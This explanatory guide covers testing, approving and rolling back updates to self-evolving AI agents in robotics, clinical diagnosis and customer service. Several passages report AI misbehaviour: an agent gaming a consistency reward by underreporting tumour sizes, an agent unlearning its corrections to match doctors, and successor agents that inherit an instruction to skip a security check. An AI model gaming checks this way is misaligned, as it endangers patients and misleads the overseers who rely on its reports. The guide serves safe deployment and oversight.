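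Testing on real parts also shows whether the agent has a correct description of the robot. In Wang's study, the agents' figure for the speed of the robot's base was too low by a factor of about 23. Their information also omitted a range of short movements in which the base stalled, and a torso lift that would have helped the robot reach the top shelf. These errors occurred in a simulator, where the correct values were available. Wang recommends measuring how each part responds and giving the agent the measurements. On physical robots, the operator has to repeat the measurements as parts wear.

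### Supervised physical trials

For the first physical trials, the canteen could use plastic cups, a slow-moving arm and a frozen copy of the skill. A supervisor holds a stop button that the agent cannot override. If the supervisor has to press it, the trial counts as a failure even if nothing broke, because otherwise a careful supervisor would make a dangerous skill look safe.

Many robots also have a software shield that blocks unsafe movements, and it needs its own test. Qin and colleagues built one for their simulated robots and measured how many safety violations it prevented. On the five tasks with a single arm, it prevented at least 98% of violations, but only by cancelling nearly every movement, because someone had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the robot's workspace. No robot completed a task with the shield on, though most would have failed anyway because they had no trained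 skill. The violation count did not reveal that the shield was blocking safe movements too. An operator can catch this error by checking that a movement known to be safe still works with the shield on.

Few physical results exist for self-evolving robots. *RoboFoundry* (Liang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that revises its memory, skills and recovery procedures while its underlying model stays fixed. The paper reports that, on physical hardware, the agent could handle robots and tasks that were new to it and kept improving after deployment.

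Because the system was still changing, these deployments can't give a success rate for one fixed version. RoboFoundry's method for accepting repairs is also weak because the same model proposes a change and judges it, without a new physical trial. To decide whether a repair should become a general rule, the system applies the proposed rule to records of past failures and scores its own proposals against the repairs that worked.

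ENPIRE lets coding agents improve the control policies of real robots. According to Wang, it reached near-perfect success on tasks that require dexterity, with automatic checks and an automatic reset after each attempt. Qin and colleagues note that the ENPIRE paper describes neither a gate for retrained policies nor a way to roll them back. An operator using ENPIRE would have to add both safeguards.

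### What a run without failures can show

Suppose the gentle grip holds in 300 physical trials out of 300. If it drops a glass with probability p in each trial, the chance of 300 trials without a drop is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The operator can calculate the highest p that would still produce such a run 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

With 95% confidence, the grip therefore drops at most about one glass in a hundred. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of trials:

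| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The true rate may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. At the 1% limit, a robot that handles 500 glasses a day would drop five. A canteen might tolerate that, but it would not accept a 1% chance of hitting a person each time the arm moves. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials, or 150 hours at three minutes each. To guard against serious accidents, operators therefore also need protections that do not depend on the skill, such as barriers or a motor too weak to injure anyone.

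The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the real work and that someone notices every failure. If the canteen tests 30 glasses ten times each, and each glass either always slips or never does, the canteen has 30 independent observations instead of 300, and the limit rises to 9.5%. Simulated trials don't count towards the total, because 10,000 simulated grips on dry glass don't show how often the robot drops a wet one.

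The operator also has to fix the number of trials in advance and count every failure. Anyone who restarts the count after each drop will eventually get 300 good trials in a row. One drop in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

By the same arithmetic, the twelve rejected versions in the peg experiment are weak evidence that the gate reliably catches damaged versions. Even if the twelve were independent, the gate could miss up to 22% of similarly damaged versions. If they count as only four independent observations, it could miss up to 53%.

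Changing a skill restarts the count because p applies to only one version. If the agent adjusts the grip after 150 trials without a drop, and the new version then completes 150 trials without a drop, the limit for the new version is 2%, not the 1% that 300 trials would give. Combining the two runs would assume that the change did no harm, which is what the trials are meant to test. The count also restarts for every skill that uses the changed one. In Wang's robot, for example, the grasping skill called the skills for approaching an object and moving the arm, so a change to either would restart the count for grasping.

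### Limited operation and the robot's identity

Once the supervised trials are done, the canteen might let the robot unload only glasses, at half speed and after closing time. Weeks of this work can reveal worn gripper pads or an unusual glass that no trial included. The work also adds to the count, as long as the skill stays frozen and someone checks for breakages.

If the robot needs a safety certificate, a canary of this kind may force the operator to certify the robot again. The certificate may identify the robot by a hash, a short code computed from the robot's software and settings that changes when they do. If the hash covers the version of every skill, even a brief trial of a new grip changes it.

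*ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by computing the hash from the skills' names, the safety policies and a few other fixed items, but not the skills' versions. Updating the "grasp" skill from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 leaves the hash unchanged, but adding a skill or editing a safety policy changes it. The hash stayed constant through 100 canary releases on a simulated arm, and through 50 deliberate crashes during such releases. The team leaves physical trials at scale to later work.

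The hash stays constant by design, because nothing it covers changes during a canary. It shows that the robot has the same list of skills and the same safety policies as before, but it doesn't show that the robot behaves as it did when it was certified. The hash would be the same whether the robot's grip dropped one glass in ten or none. Qin and colleagues argue that a robot certified once could receive new versions of its skills under the same certificate, but a certifier would first have to accept the operator's tests in place of its own. The operator can keep a second hash that covers the exact versions, weights and settings, and restart the trial count whenever a change in any of these affects the skill.

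## How to test updates to clinical agents before they affect patients

A clinical agent helps to diagnose or treat patients, for example by reading scans, suggesting tests or drafting prescriptions. Testing an update on patients could harm them, so the operator first tests it on the records of people whom doctors have already treated.

Suppose an eye clinic has an agent that looks for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve and can cause blindness. The agent reads photographs of the back of the eye and suggests discharging the patient, rechecking them in a few months or referring them to a specialist. It has now built a tool that measures the optic cup, a hollow in the head of the nerve that grows as the disease progresses. The new tool could go through five stages:

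| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What would justify moving on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrospective cohort | The candidate and the incumbent read the clinic's old photographs | Whether the candidate finds more of the known disease | A gain above the declared minimum, with no rise in dangerous errors |
| External cohort | Both versions read old photographs from another hospital | Whether the gain survives other cameras, patients and habits of record-keeping | The gain persists, or the operator restricts the update to sites like its own |
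| Silent trial | The candidate reads today's photographs, but clinicians don't see its output | Whether it copes with live data, and what it would have advised | Few technical failures, and enough confirmed cases to limit the possible rate of missed disease |
| Supervised use | Clinicians see the advice and make the decision | How the advice changes their decisions | The advice prevents clearly more errors than it causes |
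| Prospective comparison | Chance decides which clinicians or clinics get the update | Whether patients do better | Better outcomes, or equally good ones with another declared benefit, would justify wider use |

### Old records and a second hospital

The first stage is a backtest and needs the same precautions as any other backtest. Medical records add a difficulty because they contain a firm diagnosis only for patients who had further examinations. If the clinic missed a patient's disease and discharged her, she is recorded as healthy, and a candidate that detects the disease is marked wrong. The clinic can reduce this error by asking specialists to reread a sample of the photographs.

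An update that passes tests at the clinic where it was developed may have learned that clinic's peculiarities. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026) tested for this with DxEvolve, a diagnostic agent that stores lessons from past cases. It reports that the lessons also helped on records from the Chinese PLA General Hospital, which is in a different health system, even with types of disease that were missing from the agent's initial store. This is good evidence that the lessons carry over, though it comes from old records.

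An update that fails at the second hospital may still be useful at the first. For example, an agent might learn that hazy patches on lung scans from one hospital's scanner are usually caused by a fault in the scanner. Applying this lesson at other hospitals is dangerous, so the operator could restrict it to scans from that scanner. The operator then has to remove the lesson when the hospital replaces the scanner.

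### The silent trial

A silent trial runs a frozen candidate in shadow mode in a hospital. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, reports that they can expose faults that are hard to find in old records. For the eye clinic, these might be photographs that arrive late or without a patient number. *STEP* cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. Only one, by the same team, tested a model that reads ordinary stained tissue slides.

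The data an agent consults can change even when the agent itself is frozen. TrialGPT 2.0, the system in *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), looks for clinical trials that a patient could join. The hospitals update their lists of open trials every week, so in the prospective test, the developers recorded which list the system used for each run. Without this record, nobody could tell whether a recommendation had changed because of the system or the list.

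The rarer the serious cases are, the longer a silent trial should last. If the eye clinic sees ten patients a month with advanced glaucoma, a three-month trial will include about 30 of them. By the calculation used for the robot's grip, 30 cases without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 9.5%. Bringing that limit down to 1% would take 300 cases, or two and a half years.

The clinic also has to decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output suggests that a clinician has missed a serious disease. Someone outside the treating team could review these cases and alert the team. The clinic should then mark those patients in the results, because the agent has affected their care.

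### From advice to outcomes

In supervised use, an accurate agent can still do harm if clinicians follow it when it is wrong. The clinic can measure this by asking clinicians to record their own opinion before they see the agent's. Suppose the agent is wrong in 20 of 400 cases, and in eight of those a clinician who was right at first switches to its answer. The clinic can then compare those eight new errors with the errors the agent prevented.

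The last stage tests whether patients benefit. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes trials that randomise clinicians or whole institutions, for example to compare doctors who use a language model with doctors who don't. It also points out a trade-off in choosing which outcome to measure. Deaths matter most but have many causes besides the agent's advice, while a measure such as correct referrals is easier to attribute to the agent but less informative about patients' health.

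As with laboratory experiments, few operators could run a randomised trial for every update. They can repeat the trial after several updates, or when one update substantially changes the agent's advice.

### Why agreement with doctors is not benefit

The easiest score to compute from old records is how often the agent agrees with the doctors' decisions. Suppose doctors made the right decision for 80 of 100 patients. An agent that copies every decision scores 100% and repeats all 20 mistakes, while one that corrects ten of those mistakes scores only 90%. If a self-evolving agent also uses this score to improve itself, it will learn to stop making the corrections.

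In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called Decision2Care on 546 emergency admissions. It diagnosed 86.5% of them correctly, and its drug orders followed guidelines more often than the first-day care in patients' records did. Scoring the agent on agreement with that care would probably have penalised some of its better orders.

Following guidelines doesn't prove that an agent helps patients either. The patients never received the drugs that Decision2Care ordered, and some doctors may have had a good reason to depart from a guideline, such as an allergy. The agent matched three intensive-care clinicians at predicting deaths, but accurate predictions don't show that different treatment would have saved anyone.

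More direct evidence takes longer to arrive. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical agents, orders the available checks by delay. A program can confirm within milliseconds that the tumour size in a report matches the outline on the scan, and can check the report against a template or guideline. A biopsy that confirms or refutes the diagnosis may take days or months. Patient outcomes take longest and are the hardest to attribute to one decision.

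The fast checks are convenient during development, but an agent can learn to exploit them. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for consistent measurements, which could systematically underreport the size of tumours so that they appear stable between scans. The agent would pass every automatic check, and the harm might not become apparent until months later.

### Results for each group of patients

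An update can improve an agent's average performance while making care worse for some patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test patients are under 75 and 100 are older. An update raises correct decisions from 80% to 84% in the younger group and lowers them from 80% to 60% in the older one. The overall rate still rises, from 80% to 81.6%.

Self-evolution can widen such gaps over time. Zhu and colleagues describe how an agent that trains on its own reports will see many confident descriptions of common diseases and few descriptions of rare ones. After several rounds, it may no longer consider a rare tumour, while its average performance will barely change. They recommend testing every version on the same set of rare cases, which the operator chooses before the agent starts to evolve. Pu and colleagues add that a biased pattern can persist in later versions, and that changes to how the agent selects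 its experience can reinforce it.

The operator should therefore name the groups in the target declaration, including those defined by age, sex, ethnicity, disease stage, hospital and equipment, and set a non-inferiority margin for each. Small groups need extra cases because, with only 100 older patients, the 60% in the example is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

### How MedRSI builds and tests its own tools

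MedRSI is a diagnostic agent that builds new tools in response to its own errors. It includes two safeguards for medicine, one that directs its effort towards the most harmful errors and one that delays the adoption of new tools. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedRSI*, describe a cycle with these steps:

1. The agent diagnoses a batch of patients, and an evaluator reveals the correct diagnoses afterwards.
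2. A language model grades the likely consequence of each error from 0 (negligible) to 4 (critical), under rules written for each disease in advance.
3. The agent groups similar errors, gives priority to the most harmful, and works out which ability it lacks.
4. It builds a tool by writing code, combining existing tools or training a new model.
5. It tries the tool on one group of patients. If the results improve at all, the tool enters an experimental pool and stays frozen from then on.
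6. The agent diagnoses three further groups of patients with and without the tool. The tool becomes permanent only if it passes this trial.

The priority of each error in step 3 is:

priority = 1 + λ × (grade ÷ 4)

Wu and colleagues set λ at 2. If the agent calls early glaucoma "suspect" and recommends a prompt recheck, the error might get grade 1 and a priority of 1.5. If it calls advanced glaucoma normal and discharges the patient, the error might get grade 3 and a priority of 2.5. The clinical cost is the average of grade ÷ 4 over all patients, with correct diagnoses counting as zero.

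To pass step 6, a tool must raise balanced accuracy by more than 0.5 points on average without raising the average clinical cost. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of ill patients the agent identifies and the share of healthy patients it clears.

The agent started without medical tools and ran for 20 rounds on two public collections of images. It proposed 118 tools, of which 41 entered the pool and 16 became permanent. Balanced accuracy rose from 56.2% to 94.1% for glaucoma and from 56.5% to 82.3% for heart disease. MedAgent-Pro, which uses tools designed by human experts, had reached 90.4% and 77.8%. The final scores come from separate test patients. Five complete runs on glaucoma ended between 93.4% and 94.7%.

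Wu and colleagues also removed the safeguards one at a time on the glaucoma task:

| Version | Balanced accuracy after 20 rounds | After 30 rounds | Patients with a serious or critical error after 20 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full MedRSI | 94.1% | 94.4% | 1.5% |
| All errors have equal priority | 88.7% | 88.3% | 4.0% |
| One trial group instead of three | 90.6% | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Tools become permanent after step 5 | 82.4% | 76.9% | 5.1% |

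Immediate adoption led by one point after eight rounds, but then the bad tools began to affect later ones. One tool, which scored the texture of the nerve's rim, raised balanced accuracy by 6.1 points in its first test. It then lowered accuracy by 2.3, 5.4 and 3.1 points in the next three groups because it was sensitive to the camera and lighting. The agent used it in 81% of later glaucoma cases and within four rounds had built three more tools that processed its misleading scores. With the delay in place, MedRSI rejected the texture tool.

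### What MedRSI leaves untested

A tool can pass the trial in step 6 even if it makes results worse in some groups, because the rule uses an average. For example, a tool that gains four points in one group and loses one point in each of the other two would pass. The groups are also small. The glaucoma trials shared 200 images, of which about 23 would show the disease if it was as common there as in the test set. Detecting one more of those cases raises balanced accuracy by about two points, four times the required margin. The heart disease trials shared 19 people, and one more correct diagnosis is worth at least four points. The table shows that testing on three groups filters out more bad tools than testing on one, but a single tool's success in its trial is weak evidence that it helps.

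The figures for advanced glaucoma are also hard to reconcile. MedRSI reportedly found 97.9% of advanced cases and missed advanced disease in 0.4% of test cases. If both figures refer to the 200 test images, nearly 40 of those images would have to show advanced glaucoma, but only 23 show glaucoma at any stage.

A separately prompted copy of the agent's underlying model grades the harm of errors. The correct diagnoses come from outside the model, but the two copies could share blind spots about which errors matter. Clinicians scored a set of cases to calibrate the grades before the run, which reduces this risk.

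Wu and colleagues report results by disease stage, hospital and image quality, but not by age, sex or ethnicity. In patients with suspected glaucoma, the full system scored 80.2%, compared with 83.7% when all errors had equal priority. Missing fewer advanced cases may justify the lower score in this group, but clinicians should know about the trade-off when they make that choice.

MedRSI has completed only the first of the five stages. In another experiment, it learned to combine three kinds of eye examination using records from two eye centres, and its balanced accuracy rose from 79.2% to 92.1%. But the researchers split the records by patient rather than by centre, so the agent could learn from both centres before the test. They acknowledge that prospective studies still need to examine how clinicians use such agents and whether patients benefit.

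### How few systems have reached patients

MedRSI is typical in this respect. Zhu and colleagues reviewed more than 300 studies of medical agents, mainly in imaging, from January 2022 to June 2026. They found no fully autonomous system, and they call clinical self-evolution an "aspirational frontier". Companies are concentrating on note-taking and on sorting urgent cases, where hospitals can measure the time saved and liability is limited. The survey doesn't record which systems hospitals use, so it can't be used to count them.

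The survey's strongest example is an oncology agent by Ferber and colleagues, which it describes as "prospectively validated". But the agent's paper, published in *Nature Cancer* in 2025, reports a test on 20 realistic patient cases, not a trial on live patients.

Prospective evidence on language models in live care comes from systems that don't update themselves. One of the largest studies, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), tested AI Consult, which runs in the background during visits and alerts the clinician to possible errors. The study compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 visits at clinics in Nairobi. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. However, the outcomes that patients reported in follow-up calls did not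 differ significantly between the two groups.

Both results are compatible with a real benefit. Many people who visit a primary-care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so an effect on health could be too small to detect. But the tool may also have led clinicians to write fuller notes, which would make their care look better to reviewers.

The number of visits also overstates the amount of evidence, because visits to the same clinician resemble each other. Statisticians adjust for this as follows:

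effective number of visits = total visits ÷ [1 + (visits per clinician − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ (rho) measures how similar one clinician's visits are to each other, from 0 (no more alike than visits to different clinicians) to 1 (identical). With 100 clinicians, 400 visits each and a ρ of 0.02, the 40,000 visits provide about as much information as 4,450 independent ones. An operator planning such a study should recruit more clinicians before adding visits per clinician.

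Some prospective studies don't measure health as their main outcome. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) asked participants to rate their experience of using an AI system to prepare for an appointment. Three clinicians later rated the safety and quality of the conversations in which participants finished preparing, but not of those that participants abandoned, perhaps because the advice was poor.

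### Changes that regulators can approve in advance

Regulators usually approve a medical device in one fixed form, but a self-evolving agent keeps changing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) partly solves this with the predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed tests and the device keeps its intended use. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends limiting the plan to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify.

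The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule and, according to Zhu and colleagues, classes most medical AI as high-risk. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements, after any "substantial modification". If a system continues to learn after release, changes to it don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

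These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The device rules already apply and will continue alongside the AI Act, so a change that the Act permits may still need approval under them.

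Suppose the company that makes the eye clinic's agent has an authorised plan to retrain the cup-measuring model twice a year. Two updates are ready:

| | Inside the plan | Outside the plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The update | The company retrains the model on 5,000 newer photographs from the same type of camera | The agent builds a tool that combines the photograph with a test of the patient's field of vision and recommends eye drops |
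| What the plan says | It names this model, the source of the photographs and the training method | It mentions neither the second test nor treatment |
| Evidence | The model must pass the agreed test on 1,000 sealed photographs from three hospitals, with a limit on losses in each patient group | The plan contains no test for advice on treatment |
| In the United States | The company may release the model if it passes | The company needs new authorisation, because the intended use has changed |
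| Under the AI Act | The change is not substantial if the first assessment covered it | The agent needs a new assessment |

The second update stays outside the plan however well it scores. The company also can't use the first update if it fails the agreed test, and can't lower the standard afterwards so that it passes.

Many of a self-evolving agent's changes are harder to classify. If the agent saves a note in its memory that dark rims should be ignored in photographs from one camera, it has changed how it diagnoses glaucoma without any retraining. The plan doesn't cover that, so the company would have to block such notes or get a plan that defines which notes the agent may write and how to test them.

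MedRSI's results suggest that a manufacturer could foresee some of these changes. When Wu and colleagues ran the system with four underlying models, 11 of the 16 kinds of tool appeared with all four, including tools for outlining and measuring parts of the eye and heart. A plan could describe tools like these in advance. MedRSI's response to having too few contrast-enhanced heart scans would be much harder to foresee. It trained a model to turn 2,716 ordinary scans into artificial contrast scans, then used the artificial scans to train another model that estimates how well the heart pumps.

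## How to prepare rollback and decide who must approve an update

An update can pass every test, and even have a regulator's advance approval, and still fail in use. The operator therefore prepares a way back before the candidate handles its first real case. Keeping the old program is not enough, because much of what a self-evolving agent has learned is stored elsewhere:

| Part | What the operator saves before release | What can go wrong otherwise |
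| --- | --- | --- |
| Code and prompt | The exact versions, settings and model name | The old prompt runs with new code that reads it differently |
| Memory | A full copy, and a log of every later entry | The faulty entries stay, or good ones disappear with them |
| Index, which the agent uses to search its memory | A copy, or a tested way to rebuild it | Searches still return entries that the operator has removed |
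| Skills and tools | Every version, and which skills call which | An old skill calls a new one that expects different inputs |
| Weights | The previous checkpoint | The operator has to retrain the model and hope for the same behaviour |
| Permissions | The list of accounts, spending limits and access rights | The old version keeps the new version's higher refund limit |
| Queued actions | A list of scheduled emails and payments, and a way to cancel them | The payments go out after the rollback |

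The copies should all come from the same moment, since Monday's prompt may refer to a skill that the agent only wrote on Tuesday.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes systems that can only restore a stored fact. Fewer still can undo an effect on the outside world, such as a payment.

### Restoring a version and undoing its effects

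Suppose the shop's agent rewrites its prompt and then emails 200 customers that they have 60 days to return goods, when the limit is 30. Restoring the old prompt takes a minute but doesn't recall the emails, so the shop has to send a correction or honour the longer limit. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which deals with agents that operate software through its on-screen interface, calls this compensation, meaning a second action that offsets the first.

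If the shop also restores that morning's memory, the agent will have no record of the emails and may tell a customer that the shop never sent one. The shop therefore has to keep the log of outside actions separate from the memory that the rollback replaces, and give the restored agent access to it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) mentions a system, ACRFence, that records irreversible effects to limit what an agent retries after a restore.

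Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is responsible must be able to write it back without help, and outsiders must not have seen or acted on the changed state. The emails fail the last condition no matter how much the shop has saved.

A rollback can also destroy good work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on text files, restoring a saved copy erased whatever another person had written since the agent's edit. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, kept later changes to other paragraphs and did not merge edits that overlapped. If a supervisor corrected a dozen memory entries at lunchtime, the shop likewise needs to merge those corrections into the restored memory.

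### When an update may go live without a person

Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, propose that an update may go live without human approval only if the operator has kept the old version and measured how reliable the verifier is.

They measure the verifier's strength, σ (sigma), by comparing its verdicts with those of a trusted reference:

σ = (ad − bc) ÷ √[(a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)]

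Here a is the number of correct approvals, b wrong approvals, c wrong rejections and d correct rejections. Perfect agreement gives a σ of 1. A verifier that approves everything gets 0, however many cases deserve approval. In one test, a language model acting as judge approved 30 of 38 successful customer-service conversations and 4 of 42 failed ones, which gives a σ of 0.70.

Recoverability has three measures:

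- **Re-approval (g)** is 0 if the operator can simply write the old version back. It is 1 if someone has to create an undo, which then needs approval from the verifier that let the mistake through.
- **Restoration fidelity (ρ, rho)** is the share of a fixed set of test tasks that have the same outcome after the undo as before the update.
- **Blast radius (β, beta)** is the share of test tasks whose outcome changed while the update was in use.

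To allow for noise, Wang and Qi compare ρ and β with the values they get from running the unchanged agent twice. The rule requires only that g is 0 and that σ reaches a minimum. Each operator has to set that minimum according to the damage a bad update could do, because the experiments didn't produce one that suits every platform.

Wang and Qi's platform promotes changes to prompts, tool definitions and skills automatically. A person must approve weight updates, even though the platform keeps the previous weights, because the judge that checks the training data can fail unnoticed. When the platform blocks an update, it records which condition is missing so that staff can see what needs their attention.

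On one platform, a judge was supposed to give a training set a lower score if a few source tasks supplied most of the examples. In the configuration in use, it returned exactly 0.25 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the set was. The same thing happened in 9 of 37 configurations, with no error message. An operator can catch this failure by deleting the information the judge is supposed to use and checking whether the score changes.

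The rollback experiments used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. When Wang and Qi restored a saved prompt, the agent's results matched its earlier ones on 95% of tasks, the same rate as between two runs of the unchanged agent. They then hid the old prompt and had a model write the reversal. Across its three attempts, agreement with the earlier results averaged 16 percentage points below normal. While three approved updates were in use, they changed the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. Twenty outcomes went from success to failure and 18 from failure to success, so the average score barely changed.

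There is less evidence for requiring a strong verifier. Weaker verifiers tended to pick worse updates, but with only 20 test tasks the trend could be due to chance. The experiments also covered only prompt edits, so the verdicts on other kinds of updates are based on the definitions rather than on tests.

### Four updates under the rule

The rule gives these results for four updates from the earlier examples:

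| Update | Is there a way back? | Is the verifier's strength known? | Who decides | What rollback leaves behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The shop's agent adds "ask for the order number first" to its prompt | Yes, the old prompt | Yes, the shop compared its judge with supervisors' decisions | The platform | Conversations that have already taken place |
| The agent permanently deletes a customer's data at her request | No, because keeping a copy would defeat the purpose | It makes no difference | A person | Nothing can bring the data back |
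| The eye clinic retrains its cup-measuring model | Yes, if it keeps the old weights | Not until the clinic has compared the verifier with confirmed diagnoses | A person | Advice that clinicians have already followed |
| The canteen robot adopts a gentler grip | Yes, the old skill | Not until the canteen has compared the simulator with physical trials | A person | Broken glasses |

If the agent deletes memories only to tidy its notes, the shop can keep a copy and treat the deletion like a prompt edit. But a permanent deletion complicates later rollbacks, because an older copy of the memory may still contain the customer's data. After restoring an older copy, the shop has to repeat every deletion request it has carried out since that copy was made.

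The rule is too lenient for the robot. Once the canteen has measured its simulator, a new grip could go live without anyone's approval, since the old skill is easy to restore. But as Waghmare and Sufi point out, an action's reversibility doesn't determine how much harm it can do. Blast radius doesn't measure harm either, because it counts changed outcomes without weighting them by severity. An operator therefore needs a separate limit on harm, such as a cap on refunds or human approval for any skill that moves an arm near people.

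### Rejecting updates that have no way back

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) requires each update to an agent's harness to come with one program that records the relevant settings beforehand and another that reverses the change. It applies and then undoes the update from many different starting states, and accepts the update only if the harness reliably returns to where it began.

Suppose an update sets a time limit of 60 seconds. If the old limit was 30, the undo has to restore 30, but if there was no limit, it has to delete the setting. An undo that always writes 30 would pass a single test on a machine where the old limit was 30 and fail on other machines. EvoUndo requires an undo to succeed in at least 19 of 20 hidden states like those used in development, and in at least 19 of 20 with an unfamiliar structure.

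A language model proposed one change for each of 600 tasks, and 478 of the changes improved the harness. Of those 478, 197 (41%) failed the recovery test, but an operator who checked only performance would have accepted them.

When asked to repair its undo programs using the test results, the model at first rescued none of the 197. For most of them, the language it wrote the programs in lacked the necessary operations, such as restoring the order of processing steps or closing a network connection. With those operations added, the model repaired 180. In a separate set of 300 tasks, testing each undo in 20 development states instead of two cut wrong acceptances from 16.8% to zero, but it also reduced the share of updates rescued from 49.7% to 35.0%.

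A saved copy of the affected settings worked better than EvoUndo where the operator could make one. When a later update had changed a different part of the harness, saved copies recovered all 300 test cases and EvoUndo recovered 243. When the later update had changed the same part, saved copies recovered 159 and EvoUndo 131. An update is therefore much easier to undo before other updates build on it. EvoUndo doesn't cover effects outside the harness, so it could certify a change to the shop's email settings but not the emails themselves.

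### Faults that outlive their source

Removing a faulty item doesn't remove what the agent has made from it. Suppose the shop's agent stores a false note that one courier never asks for signatures, then copies the note into a summary and writes a skill that skips the signature check. If a supervisor later deletes the note, the summary and the skill remain.

In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems after deleting, correcting or replacing source material. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained available to the agent. Their method first withdraws everything derived from the source, then rebuilds what it can from sound material and returns an item to use only after validating it. This leaves no affected item available, but only if the system can identify every item derived from the source, which the experiments assumed. The agent can also lose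 a lot of memory. After deletions, 22.4% of repair candidates returned to use on one benchmark and 5.1% on another.

The operator therefore needs a lineage record, which shows what each item came from. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) counts everything the model could see when it wrote a memory as a source of that memory. This rule is cautious because a model may read ten notes and use only one. *MemShift* (2026) warns that a record of what a system read only approximates what the result depends on.

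The cautious rule can erase most of an agent's memory if each item has many sources. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which the operator deletes 1% of the turns in a set of conversations. This erased 73.0% of the agent's derived memories when it had summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it had worked on four turns at a time. An agent that writes short notes from few sources is therefore much easier to repair.

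For each item, the record should list the sources and their versions, the version of the agent that wrote it, and the later items that use it. Each outside action should link to the records it was based on, so the shop can find every refund that relied on the false note. For weights, Pu and colleagues recommend recording what went into them, including any other trained weights the operator merged into the model.

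Faults can also pass to later versions of the agent, as in the experiment where successors inherited an instruction to skip a security check. Restoring yesterday's version doesn't help if the fault entered last month, so the record also has to show when each item first appeared. A single bad refund proves that the fault exists, but Chen and colleagues note in their safety survey that proving recovery means testing every place where the fault could become active again, including in successors.

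### A rollback drill

A drill tests the way back before the operator needs it. The shop could run one on a copy of its system, with invented customers and accounts that hold no money. Staff release the bad rule that refunds every parcel reported missing, then record four things:

| Measure | What staff record | Result in this invented drill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Which signal raised the alarm, and how long after release | Refunds passed the limit after 35 minutes |
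| Time to stop | The time from the alarm to the faulty version's last action | The agent stopped after two minutes, but a batch of refunds it had started ran for another twelve |
| State restored | Agreement with the old version on 50 test tasks | 44 tasks matched, compared with 48 for two runs of the old version |
| Effects remaining | Every outside action that the rollback did not undo | 31 refunds, 31 emails and six scheduled payments that staff could still cancel |

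The batch shows that the stop command reached the agent but not the work it had delegated, a failure Pu and colleagues recommend testing for. The six tasks that did not match all concern missing parcels, so staff check the search index and find the bad rule still listed there. An operator who checked only that the old version was running again would have missed both problems.

The shop can use blast radius to plan repair work. If a faulty update changes 17% of outcomes beyond normal variation and the agent handles 300 cases before it stops, about 50 customers may have received a different result. The lineage record has to show which ones. The shop should repeat the drill whenever the agent gains a new permission or a new place to store what it learns.

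### Who approves, and what happens when they tire

Sending an update to a person helps only if they examine it. One run of the banking experiment could have produced 388 rules, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 65 hours.

Reviewers appear to check less carefully as they gain experience with agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on the code fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The study did not directly measure code quality, and the agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

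Other evidence suggests that reviewers are overloaded. At a company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the share of code changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, and Anthropic cites the figure to argue for asking users less often.

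Batching reduces the interruptions. The shop could merge duplicate rules and have a supervisor review the week's proposals and their test results on Friday. This delays useful rules, and the supervisor can miss a bad one among thirty good ones, so the shop needs to be able to remove each rule separately.

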